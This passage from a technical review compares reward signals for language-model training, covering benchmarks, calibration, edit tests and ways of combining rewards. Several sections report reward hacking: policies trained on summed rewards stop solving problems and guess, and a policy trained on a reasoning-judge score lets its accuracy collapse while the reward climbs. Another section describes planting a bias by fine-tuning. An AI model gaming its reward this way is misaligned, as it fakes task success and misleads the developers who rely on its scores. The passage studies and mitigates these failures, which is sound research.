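| Qwen2.5-7B | Probability of the response itself | 61.3% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Judge ranks all four | 58.2% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Judge states a score from 1 to 10 | 43.8% | 20.0% |

Different models score highest on pairs and on best of four, though by tiny margins. Of the two Tülu models, which share a backbone, the classifier scores 7 points higher on pairs than the implicit reward model. This gap is consistent with the sensitivity to wording described earlier.

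The four Qwen2.5-7B results differ even more, and the one with stated scores is worse than guessing. Zhou and Li's formula counts a pair as correct only if the preferred response scores strictly higher, so every tie is an error. Stated scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the software assigns a 5 if it cannot find a score after three attempts, so ties are likely. The probability of "yes" is continuous, so it will rarely tie.

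Zhou and Li do not report how often the scores tied, but counting each tie as half correct would add half the tie rate to the 43.8%. A tie rate of 12% would bring the result up to chance, and a rate of 46% would match the 66.8% from the probability of "yes". Girrbach and colleagues found a tie rate of 27% for a larger model on a 1-to-10 scale, and the same rate here would give 57%. Ties therefore probably explain why the result is below chance, and they may explain more than half of the gap between the two methods. The prompts also differ, which could explain the rest. The evidence for ties is stronger for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored only 30.0% on pairs with stated scores. If it was right at least half the time when its scores differed, it must have tied on at least 40% of pairs.

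Zhou and Li measured stability under rewording, meaning how often all three wordings of a prompt produced the same ranking of the four responses. The rankings matched 58.0% of the time for the Skywork classifier. They matched only 16.3% of the time for Qwen3-235B when it ranked all four at once, despite nearly equal accuracy, and 1.6% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B. Stability does not imply accuracy, since a signal that ignored the prompt and always favoured the longest response would be perfectly stable. The two DPO models tested kept the same ranking 56% and 59% of the time but were right on only about 55% of pairs.

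The benchmark mainly tests whether a signal can match a style to a request. Zhou and Li checked that the maths and code responses were correct, so a signal's ability to detect errors, such as a wrong dose, hardly affects its score.

### Outcome and process models across subjects

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) compared outcome and process models, each as a classifier and as a generative judge. All four started from the same language model. The outcome judge wrote a check of the whole solution and answered "yes" or "no", while the process judge checked each step and stopped at the first error. Each judge's score was the average probability of "yes" over several written checks.

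In maths, where people had labelled the training steps, the results matched earlier research. The process classifier beat the outcome classifier, and both judges beat both classifiers. The researchers then trained and tested the models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, using step labels from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The two classifiers were about equal in best-of-N selection, the process judge came last, and the outcome judge did best overall. The pattern held for smaller and different base models.

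One explanation is that process models penalise solutions that recover from a mistake. Suppose a response to the dose question calculates 180 divided by 120 as 1.6, notices the error and ends with the correct 7.5 ml. An outcome model should accept it, but a process model trained to treat everything after the first error as wrong will reject it. Such solutions made up 15.3% of ProcessBench. Process models did particularly badly on them, and using a larger base model made the process models' results worse but improved the outcome models' results. When Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, the outcome models' performance fell sharply, so these models were not simply recognising correct answers.

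Long solutions also give a process model more chances to reject a correct step. If it wrongly rejects each correct step with 5% probability, independently of the others, a flawless solution passes 77% of the time with five steps but only 36% of the time with 20. Lee and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the expected squared error in the logarithm of the score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps for process models but stays below a fixed limit for outcome models. In the experiments, both process models performed worse relative to the outcome models as solutions grew longer.

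Label noise is another possible cause, since language models make mistakes when they label steps in law or medicine. When Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human labels in the maths data, the process classifier became much less accurate. The process judge was robust to this noise, so they offer a different explanation for its poor results outside maths. They had kept a written check for training only if its verdicts matched the labels on every step up to the first error. Checks of long solutions often failed this test, which left the process judge with few long examples. It tended to gain less over majority voting in subjects where the filter had shifted the length of the examples more (a correlation of −0.625). Better labels and a looser filter let more examples through but did not substantially reduce the shift or improve the results, so this explanation has not yet been tested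 directly.

### Open-ended questions

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) had 25 people rate each of 750 responses to 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. It also collected 25 judgements on each of 500 response pairs. The researchers compared the average human ratings with scores from six reward models, four judges and 56 language models. For the language models, they used the probability each model gave to the response.

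All three kinds of score tracked the human averages less closely when responses were similar in quality or people disagreed about them. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are poorly calibrated in these cases. They argue that a reward model may give very different scores to two responses that people like equally, and that training will then favour one of them for no good reason.

Part of the drop would occur even if a signal had the same error on every response, because selecting responses of similar quality removes the large differences that are easiest to rank. Strong disagreement among raters also makes their average less certain. The results show that these signals are less informative for such responses, but the correlations alone cannot show that the signals' errors are larger.

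Average ratings hide disagreement, as pooled preference labels do. A metaphor that half the raters love and half dislike may score the same as one that everyone finds acceptable.

### Why the signals disagree about the dose

This table collects the scores that earlier sections gave to the two answers in the dose example.

| Signal | Rule | Response A (7.5 ml) | Response B (8 ml) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
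| Classifier | Reward | 1.2 | 2.0 | B |
| Implicit reward | Summed log ratio × 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | B |
| Implicit reward | Log ratio per token × 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | A |
| Process reward model | Lowest step score | 0.65 | 0.30 | A |
| Process reward model | Last step score | 0.65 | 0.70 | B |
| Generative judge | Most likely score | 7 | 7 | Tie |
| Generative judge | Expected score | 7.1 | 7.4 | B |
| Rubric | Weighted sum | 0.46 | 0.54 | B |
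| Rubric | Criteria in groups | 0.46 | 0 | A |

Some of these disagreements arise because the signals measure different things. The lowest step score reflects B's faulty division, while the weighted sum reflects its extra advice. Both can be accurate, so more training data would not make them agree. The recovered solutions in the experiment by Lee and colleagues are a similar case, since a model that rejects them may have correctly detected a wrong step. Adding or removing a rubric can also change what a judge measures. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, judges with and without a rubric agreed on only 27.8% of prompts.

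Other reversals come from the scoring rule. The lowest and last step scores come from the same process model on the same steps, and both rubric totals use the same six verdicts. A developer can find these reversals with little compute by applying another rule to the stored scores. If the winner changes, the developer needs to compare the two rules before retraining the model.

The remaining disagreement is error, such as the judge's failure to redo the division. Random variation also causes disagreement, so it helps to compare a signal with itself first. If a judge agrees with its own earlier verdicts on only 80% of pairs, 80% agreement with another judge is no evidence that the two have different standards.

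Precise instructions do not necessarily remove error. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven language models from different companies score 1,946 earnings call transcripts on 13 measures. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.52. It was highest for sentiment, at 0.85, and lowest, at 0.23, for a measure whose instructions specified exactly which kinds of words to count. Counting words in a text of several thousand words is hard without tools, which may partly explain the low correlation. A rubric criterion can similarly be clear to a human reader and still produce inconsistent verdicts.

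On average, only about a third of the variation in scores came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on. Another third came from some models scoring consistently higher than others, which would not affect GRPO or best-of-N with a single judge. The final third came from models disagreeing about particular transcripts, which can change the ranking.

### Comparisons that are missing

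Few studies compare the families directly. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) compared a rubric-based reward model with five classifiers on the same responses from a helpfulness and harmfulness test. In the experiments with Gemma and Qwen models, the rubric-based model agreed with the classifiers about as closely as the classifiers agreed with one another. In the GPT-OSS experiments, agreement was lower, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.45. The researchers fitted the rubric model's weights to rankings, so the result may not apply to rubrics with fixed weights. They caution that closer agreement with existing reward models isn't necessarily desirable.

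None of these studies scored one set of responses with all five families and reported how often each pair of signals agreed. RMGAP covers three families but reports only accuracy and stability. If neither signal gives tied scores, the Tülu classifier, at 62.7% accuracy, and the DPO model, at 55.4%, could agree anywhere from 18% to 93% of the time. Lee and colleagues likewise measured how well each version selects answers, but not whether the versions select the same ones. Evidence is scarcest for process reward models and rubric rewards, which none of these studies compared on the same responses. Publishing every signal's score for every response would let other researchers calculate the agreement without rerunning the models.

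## Adapting tests built for classifier reward models

Researchers have built many tests for classifier reward models, which quickly return one repeatable number per response. Each of the other four families lacks at least one of these properties. A judge's score may vary between runs, a process reward model returns a list of scores, an implicit reward depends on the reference model, and a rubric's verdicts must be weighted to produce a number. An unmodified test may measure the effects of the scoring set-up instead of which responses the signal scores higher.

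### Scoring every one-word answer

Exhaustive token search shows how much a test can change between families. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* introduced this search for classifiers. The researchers used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as the response. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 2 about 256,000, including word fragments, code and emoji. Because the search covers every token, the result does not depend on which responses the researchers chose to test.

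The ten classifiers used very different scales, with average rewards ranging from −30.4 to 16.6, so the researchers compared ranks. A classifier based on Gemma 2 ranked "LOVE" first, while one from the same developer based on Llama 3.2 ranked "freedom" first. The Gemma classifier gave its lowest rewards mostly to violent words and slurs, while the Llama classifier gave its lowest mostly to code fragments. Both also ranked some words for minority groups near the bottom, perhaps because such words often appear in rejected responses.

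Asking for the worst thing ever is a useful control. Most words that scored well on one question scored badly on the other, but a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both, so a high reward for one of these words is weak evidence about values.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured the difference between Llama and Gemma with a psychological dictionary that lists words for agency, or individual goals ("freedom", "success"), and communion, or relationships ("love", "family"). They put 54 versions of the question, half positive and half negative, to ten leading classifiers. On the positive versions, Llama-based classifiers ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on the negative versions. The preference is relative, since even the Llama-based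 classifiers had more communion words than agency words among their top ten tokens (3.7 against 2.3 on average). The Gemma-based ones had five communion words and no agency words.

To rule out differences in training data, the researchers trained their own classifiers from small Llama and Gemma models on the same preference pairs. With 77,000 pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma classifiers was widest at the start, narrowed early and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. It took about 100,000 pairs to close most of the gap. In an exploratory test, a classifier based on Qwen still differed from the Llama and Gemma ones after training on that many. A classifier therefore inherits some of its values from the language model it is built on, and training on preference data removes them slowly.

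### From rewards to log ratios

If the bias comes from the underlying language models, it should also appear in their token probabilities. The log ratio used to compare a policy with its reference model can be computed for any two language models. Christian and colleagues treated Gemma as the reference model and Llama as the trained one, so a positive ratio means that Llama gives a token a higher probability than Gemma does.

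Ranking tokens by the raw ratio brings junk to the top. Nearly all of the 85,517 tokens that the two vocabularies share are absurd answers to the question, and both models give them tiny probabilities. The ratio of two tiny probabilities can still be enormous. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

$$\text{weighted score} = \frac{p+q}{2}\,(\log q - \log p)$$

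Here *p* is the token's probability under Gemma and *q* is its probability under Llama. The table shows the calculation for two common tokens and a rare one, using invented probabilities.

| Token | *p* (Gemma) | *q* (Llama) | Raw log ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| Love | 0.50 | 0.10 | −1.61 | −0.48 |
| Code fragment | 10<sup>−12</sup> | 10<sup>−8</sup> | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

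The code fragment ranks far above Llama's other answers by raw ratio, though Llama would write it only once in a hundred million attempts. Weighting reduces its score almost to zero and leaves "Freedom" and "Love" at opposite ends of the ranking.

With the real probabilities from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, "Freedom" ranked first, at 0.50, followed by "That" and "Un", which make little sense as complete answers. "Love" ranked second to last, at −0.39, just ahead of the marker for bold text. A classifier scores each token as a complete response, but a language model's probability applies to the first token of whatever it writes next, which may be a longer word or a sentence. Multiplying this probability by the probability that the response then ends would limit the comparison to one-word answers, but this is untested.

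The weighted score is also unsuitable for long responses, because the probability of an exact text shrinks with every token. In the dose example, a 20-token answer might have a probability of about one in a billion, and a 100-token answer far less, so both weighted scores would be practically zero whatever the log ratios were.

### A planted bias and 21 comparisons

To test whether the weighted score could detect a known bias, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer positive questions with one of ten words associated with authority, such as "obedience", "tradition" and "duty". On nine questions held out of training, the fine-tuned model always gave one of those words. The researchers then compared it with the original model using eight measures, including the raw log ratio.

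When the questions used the same chat format as the training data, four measures, including the weighted score but not the raw ratio, placed all ten words in their top ten. Without that format, the weighted score tied for best with a version that uses only the altered model's probability as the weight. The researchers chose the weighted score because exchanging the two models reverses its ranking exactly. The planted bias was very strong, so the check does not show how small a difference the score can detect.

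They then compared seven Llama 3 models with three Gemma 2 models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons, and "Love" was always one of the two lowest-scoring tokens. The gap generally grew with model size. The results are consistent, but the comparisons are not independent because they reuse ten models and a single question.

The search is harder to adapt to the remaining families, and these suggestions are inferences. At the speeds measured in *Think Twice*, scoring 128,000 tokens would take a classifier about half an hour and a reasoning judge two weeks. If the judge gave scores from 1 to 10, thousands of tokens would also be tied. Scoring a short list of words by the judge's probability of "yes" would avoid both problems. A one-word answer has no steps and would meet few rubric criteria, so for process reward models and rubrics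 it makes more sense to replace single words within a full response and record which step score or verdict changes.

### Five more tests

The table shows how to adapt five other tests to each family. The procedures in ordinary type are ones researchers have tried, while those in italics are inferences from how each score works.

| Test | Classifier | Implicit reward | Process reward model | Generative judge | Rubric |
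|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits | Edit both responses and compare rankings | Paraphrase both responses; *keep their lengths equal* | Edit wording and steps; *rescore with several aggregation rules* | Make good and bad edits; *subtract changes that occur without an edit* | Break one criterion and check every verdict |
| Calibration | Fit rewards to labelled responses | *Fit reward gaps to labelled pairs, separately for each reference model and length rule* | Fit step scores to step labels; *check the combined score too* | Average both option orders, then fit to labels | Count wrong passes and wrong failures; *do this for each criterion* |
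| Comparison across prompts | Keep the top 30% of a pool and check its quality | *Avoid, because a prompt-dependent term is missing* | *Compare solutions with similar numbers of steps* | Check calibration by subject and difficulty | *Score one baseline policy on every rubric* |
| Overoptimisation curve | Plot training and reference scores against KL divergence | *Use best-of-N or a weaker KL penalty than DPO used* | Plot reward and answer accuracy; *add a rule not used in training* | Plot training and reference scores, and read the outputs | Plot a panel's rubric score; judge the final responses without the rubric |
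| Repeat reliability | Rescore on different hardware | *Change the reference model and length rule* | *Divide the solution into steps differently* | Sample several verdicts and swap the order | Repeat every verdict and check the ranking |

### Edits that should and should not matter

An edit test needs a rule for what counts as a failure. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) edited pairs from RewardBench in 28 ways, including paraphrasing and adding typos or extra quotation marks. Strange punctuation is slightly worse style, so a lower reward may be fair. They therefore applied most edits to both responses and counted how often the better one still got the higher reward.

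In a test of seven classifiers and three generative judges, both kinds lost accuracy when the benchmark was edited. In the benchmark's maths pairs, correct solutions always put the answer in a box and wrong ones put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The classifier that ranked first before the edits lost its lead after 18 of the 28, so the original ranking was a poor guide to robustness.

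An edit that changes a response's length also changes how many log ratios an implicit reward sums. Paraphrases of equal length would separate the effect of wording from that of length. Adding or removing steps similarly affects a process reward model that combines step scores by their mean or product, as Shihab and colleagues showed for the mean. Rescoring the edited solution with the minimum would show whether the step scores changed or only the number of scores being combined.

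A test of a judge needs some records edited to break a rule and others edited to follow it. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) edited records of AI agents at work in both ways. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 15 of the 16 good records but only 11 of the 16 bad ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 12 of the good and 14 of the bad. Both were right on 26 of the 32 records, so overall accuracy hides the difference. With only 16 records of each kind, both gaps could be partly due to chance.

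Those researchers tested identical inputs separately. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise treats order effects, length bias and sensitivity to the scoring scale separately. It would also be useful to compare edited inputs with identical repeats. If a judge changes 10% of its verdicts when the same input is repeated and 14% after a paraphrase, the paraphrase accounts for only about 4 percentage points.

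### Calibration

A reward is calibrated as a probability of correctness if, for example, about 80% of the responses that score 0.8 are correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested this with a decision model from their company, FuturixAI. The model is a language model with an added layer that gives a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question instead of writing text. They asked it whether a response's final answer was correct, with the options in both orders, and averaged the probabilities.

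They then corrected the averaged probability *p* with two fitted numbers, *a* and *b*:

$$r = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

Fitting on 1,024 labelled maths responses gave *a* = 1.036 and *b* = −0.556, so the decision model had been somewhat too confident. For example, a raw probability of 0.8 becomes σ(1.036 × 1.386 − 0.556), or 0.71.

The usual summary is expected calibration error. Software sorts the responses into bins by score, finds the gap between the average score and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. A useless signal can do well on this measure. If half of all responses are correct, a signal that always returns 0.5 has an error of zero. A signal that gives every correct response 0.9 and every wrong one 0.1 has an error of 0.1, though it separates them perfectly. The Brier score, the average squared difference between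 the score and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), ranks the two signals sensibly. Lower is better, and the first signal gets 0.25 while the second gets 0.01. Agnihotri and Kapoor base their comparisons on the Brier score for this reason.

Their results for a leading Skywork classifier show why raw rewards need this treatment. Passing its rewards through a sigmoid gave a 90% chance of correctness, but the true rate was 47%. Fitting every signal on the same 100 labels helped, but the classifier still predicted correctness worse than the decision model, with Brier scores of 0.217 and 0.184. On the preference pairs in *RM-Bench*, it did much better (0.079 against 0.160). A classifier trained on preferences is best calibrated as a predictor of preferences, and the same should apply to an implicit reward, which developers also fit to preference pairs.

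Calibration can also fail when the responses change, so the researchers measured it during training. They froze the calibration fit and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on maths with GRPO. Over 25,600 of the policy's responses, the decision model's calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary judge built on the same base language model and given the same order averaging and fitting. On a set of hard problems, however, the decision model's average score was 0.28, although only 17% of the answers were correct. On code, the maths fit gave a calibration error of 0.142, and refitting on 100 code examples reduced it to 0.090. A fit on one kind of problem therefore needs new labels when the difficulty or subject changes.

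Better calibration did not clearly produce a better policy. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the decision model and to 75.5% with the ordinary judge, but the interval for the difference between the two ran from −0.5 to 3.1 points. Training on the answer key gave 76.9%. Each reward had only one training run.

Step scores can be calibrated in the same way if step labels exist. With 100 labelled solutions, the decision model's error on single steps fell from 0.073 to 0.011. The combined score for the whole solution needs a separate check, because the lowest of many noisy step scores tends to be too low even when each step is well calibrated.

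Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested step scores without human labels. They took 800 failed solutions and had the policy start again from just before the step that the decision model flagged as wrong, then from just after it. Including the flagged step cut the policy's success rate from 13.3% to 6.9%, while including a randomly chosen step changed it little, from 9.1% to 9.7%.

### Repeated verdicts

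Repeat tests matter most for judges. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran each judge three times on the same chatbot responses and measured agreement between the runs using Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llama 3.1 scored 0.265 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.507, both well below the usual threshold of 0.8.

A judge that gives the same score every time can still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave identical scores on all three runs for 97.3% of responses, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, but Llama's scores followed human ratings less closely than Qwen's did.

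Individual rubric verdicts can look reliable and still produce an unstable ranking. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, had GPT-5.5 judge the same criteria three times. Two verdicts on the same criterion agreed 94.9% of the time. But when the weighted sum of verdicts favoured one of two responses, the order held across repeats only 70.6% of the time. The sums were tied for 25.3% of all pairs.

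The dose rubric, for example, has six criteria, so comparing responses A and B takes 12 verdicts. If each verdict independently has a 95% chance of repeating, all 12 repeat only 54% of the time. B leads by 7 points to 6, and eight of the 12 possible single changes would erase that lead. A developer should therefore report how often the ranking repeats, as well as how often the verdicts do.

Taking a majority vote over several verdicts reduces this noise. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. More votes cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Asking about several criteria in one call saves money but can reduce accuracy. With four or five criteria per call, every judge tested became less accurate on long records of coding agents, often by more than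 10 points, while the effect on research reports was small and mixed.

### Two kinds of rubric error

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which way a judge errs, as Leung and colleagues found with citations. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) compared two automated verifiers whose F1 scores showed no clear difference, but one wrongly marked about 45 more criteria as failed than the other did on each pass through the test set.

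Suppose a judge passes a share *u* of unmet criteria and fails a share *v* of met ones. On a criterion with weight *w*, a response that meets it then outscores one that does not by an average of

$$w\,(1 - u - v)$$

For the correct dose, *w* is 4. If *u* is 0.2 and *v* is 0.1, A earns 3.6 points on average and B earns 0.8, so A's advantage shrinks from 4 points to 2.8. With perfect verdicts on the other criteria, B's overall lead grows from 1 point to 2.2. The same error rates would matter much less on the tone criterion, so it makes sense to measure them for each important criterion, though this recommendation is an inference.

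A judge's error rates also depend on the task, so rates measured on one task are a poor guide to another. Peng and colleagues compared judges with 2,458 human labels and found GPT-5.4 strict on coding records but permissive on research reports. The errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% to 21% on average.

### Comparing prompts and tracking optimisation

Calibration by subject and difficulty shows whether a judge's score of 0.8 means the same thing on different prompts. Rubrics have no equivalent check, although some are much harder to satisfy than others. Yazdani and colleagues trained a model to predict a criterion's difficulty from its text, but its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.38 to 0.48 with observed difficulty. Scoring several responses from one baseline policy on every rubric would compare the rubrics' difficulty more directly.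 A response could then be rated by how far its score exceeds the baseline's on the same prompt.

Overoptimisation curves need a special precaution for implicit rewards. Let *π* be the DPO model that supplies the reward and *π′* a new policy trained against it. If the new training uses the same *β* and reference model as DPO, the objective simplifies:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\!\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi)$$

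The right-hand side is highest when *π′* equals *π*, so ideal training would reproduce the DPO model. To see what happens under stronger optimisation, a developer has to lower the KL penalty or use best-of-N with a large N.

For a process reward model, a developer can also track a second aggregation rule that is not used in training. For example, if training uses the minimum step score, and that minimum keeps rising while the mean step score and answer accuracy stay flat, the policy has probably learned to exploit the minimum. For rubrics, a developer can also track the share of wrongly credited criteria as an early warning.

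A calibrated judge's average reward is on the same scale as true accuracy, so the gap between them can replace the usual pair of curves. In the main experiment by Agnihotri and Kapoor, average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below true accuracy for all 100 training steps. That is a good sign, but the run was short. Some of the policies that Liu and colleagues trained against reasoning judges began exploiting those judges only after 700 steps.

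## Choosing and combining signals

The right reward signal depends on what a program can check, how strongly training will optimize the policy against the score, and how much each score costs to produce. Most jobs need more than one signal, and even well-chosen signals can fail if they are combined badly.

### Five questions in order

1. Can a program check the answer exactly? If so, make that check the main reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence. Watch for correct answers that the program rejects because of their format, and for a growing share of groups in which every response gets the same reward.
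2. Must each step be sound? To choose among finished solutions or guide a search, use a process reward model. Liu and colleagues conclude that these often beat outcome models in selection, but that the advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning. In training, reward the reasoning only when the final answer is correct. The warning sign is that responses get longer while accuracy stays flat.
3. Can someone write the requirements down? If so, use a rubric that separates essential requirements from extras, and let code check whatever it can. Stop and look if judges who don't see the rubric start to prefer the untrained model. If nobody can write the requirements down, use a judge that compares pairs, or a classifier if the judge is too expensive. An implicit reward makes sense mainly for a developer who already has a DPO model and its reference model, and its rankings need a check on paraphrased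 responses.
4. How much optimisation will the signal face? A classifier is usually enough for best-of-N with a small N. Hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning call for a stronger judge and a second measurement that plays no part in the reward. The warning sign is a training score that rises while the second measurement does not.
5. What does each score cost? In *Autorubric* (2026), a Gemini 3 Flash judge cost about $12 for 50 training steps of a 4-billion-parameter policy, with seven or eight criteria per prompt. For larger jobs, Liu and colleagues suggest a cascade, in which a cheap signal handles most responses and an expensive one handles the rest. Check a sample of what the cheap signal throws away.

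### Adding, multiplying and gating

Suppose a developer scores the dose answers for correctness, friendliness and useful advice, each from 0 to 1. Response C gives the same dose as A and the same explanation and advice as B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dose | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Friendliness | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Advice | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
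| Gate | 0.40 | 0 | 0.93 |

The sum lets B's style hide its wrong dose. The product stops that, but it also gives A zero for lacking advice, so a policy that writes only answers like A and B learns nothing about the dose. A gate uses one signal to decide whether the others count at all. The version in the table comes from Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*:

$$R = c\,\frac{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k s_k}{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k}$$

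Here *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *s<sub>k</sub>* are the other scores, and *λ<sub>k</sub>* is the weight on each of them (1 in the table). All correct answers and no wrong ones receive a reward.

Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on maths with two yes-or-no rewards, one for a correct answer and one for using fewer than 200 tokens. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts solved a new problem.

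| Reward | Solved in four attempts | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal sum | 22.0% | 9 |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Both required | 21.9% | 9 |
| Gate | 58.1% | 175 |

With the summed rewards, the policy stopped working through the problems and just guessed. Requiring both correctness and brevity, which is equivalent to multiplying two yes-or-no rewards, also failed because a correct 300-token solution earned nothing. The gate reduced accuracy by 5 points and response length by 44%.

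Lowering the weight on brevity did not help because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose, for example, that friendliness has a weight of 0.1, and that all eight responses in a group have the wrong dose but two are friendly. The friendly responses score 0.1 and the others 0, so their advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as with a weight of 1. In groups with no correct response, the weight cancels out and the policy learns only to be friendly.

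A weight can also work for one policy and fail for another. In a second test, Li and colleagues rewarded negative final answers, which were correct on only about 5% of problems. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the 4-billion-parameter policy solved 61.6% of problems, but a 1.7-billion-parameter policy gave negative answers almost every time and solved 4.0%. With the gate, both policies' results stayed close to those from training on correctness alone. The extra rewards in these tests were artificial and correctness could be checked exactly, so the results are weaker evidence about gates that depend on a fallible judge.

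In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) saw the same failure with an equally weighted sum of rewards for accuracy, format and length. In five training steps, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Their remedy still sums the rewards but raises the weight of whichever one is lagging, unstable or no longer improving. Average accuracy on three maths tests was 60.7% with these changing weights and 37.5% with fixed ones.

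A gate leaves little to learn from when nearly every response fails. If a policy gets the dose right 1% of the time, a group of eight contains no correct response 92% of the time. All eight rewards are then zero, so GRPO changes nothing. At a success rate of 10%, this happens to 43% of groups, and at 50% to fewer than 1%. The obvious remedy is to choose problems that the policy sometimes solves. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) prepared for training by removing every problem that a reference model never solved.

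A developer can also keep a signal out of the reward and use it only as a check. Once the signal enters the reward, the policy learns to satisfy it and the developer needs a new check. Choosing a checkpoint by its score also mildly optimises for that score. *Autorubric* picked the best of ten checkpoints by their scores on 81 prompts, then reported a gain from 0.756 to 0.795 on those same prompts. The gain on new prompts would probably be smaller.

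### Rewarding the answer and the reasoning

Tan and colleagues also tested reasoning scores as the only reward. A judge model, gpt-oss-20b, was given each maths problem with a reference solution and scored the policy's reasoning 0, 0.5 or 1. They call this a process reward, although it scores the solution as a whole rather than each step.

The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, reached 44.0% accuracy on OlympiadBench competition problems in the first 300 training steps. Its responses then grew much longer, because wordy solutions scored higher, and accuracy stopped improving. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the reward climbed to its maximum. By the end, the policy was writing memorised text unrelated to the question.

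| Reward | Peak accuracy on OlympiadBench |
|---|---|
| Reasoning score only | 44.0%, then collapse |
| Correct answer only | 46.3% |
| Correct answer × reasoning score | 46.7% |
| PAPO | 51.3% |

Multiplying the two scores prevented the collapse but barely improved on checking answers alone. PAPO instead computes two advantages and adds them. One compares all responses in the group by whether the answer is correct. The other compares only the correct responses, by their reasoning scores.

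Suppose two of four responses are correct, with reasoning scores of 1 and 0.5. PAPO gives the four responses correctness advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1 and reasoning advantages of +1, −1, 0 and 0, for totals of 2, 0, −1 and −1. Multiplying the correctness and reasoning scores before normalising gives advantages of 1.51, 0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. The correct response with the higher reasoning score leads the other correct one by 2 under PAPO and by 1.21 under the product.

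When every answer in a group is correct, the product and PAPO give the same advantages. Such groups therefore can't explain the difference between the two methods, though Tan and colleagues partly attribute the product's weak result to them because similar reasoning scores leave little to learn from. PAPO's benefit must come from groups with both correct and incorrect answers, or from the different responses that the policy writes later in training as a result.

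PAPO did better than training on answers alone in 28 of 30 comparisons across five models and six tests. The content of the reasoning scores mattered, since replacing them with random numbers gave worse results than using no reasoning score. However, the judge always had a reference solution, which many tasks lack.

The simpler product did much better in *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of process-outcome alignment that shares only its name with the training method of Cui and colleagues. Experts marked 2,530 solutions to university-level science and maths problems, both for the final answer and for whether the derivation supports it. In an earlier sample of 2,500 prompts, 17% of responses reached the right answer through a flawed derivation.

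They then trained two Qwen3 base models with gpt-oss-120b as the verifier. One reward required only a correct answer, and the other also required a sound derivation.

| Test | 8B, answer only | 8B, both | 14B, answer only | 14B, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 21.0% | 29.6% | 28.9% | 37.1% |
| SuperGPQA | 26.9% | 31.0% | 41.3% | 31.6% |
| Average of seven tests | 37.1% | 41.7% | 43.2% | 47.1% |

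The second reward raised scores on every test except one. The larger model lost almost 10 points on SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions. The verifier caught only 46% of the lucky guesses in a benchmark filtered to favour solutions that are hard to verify.

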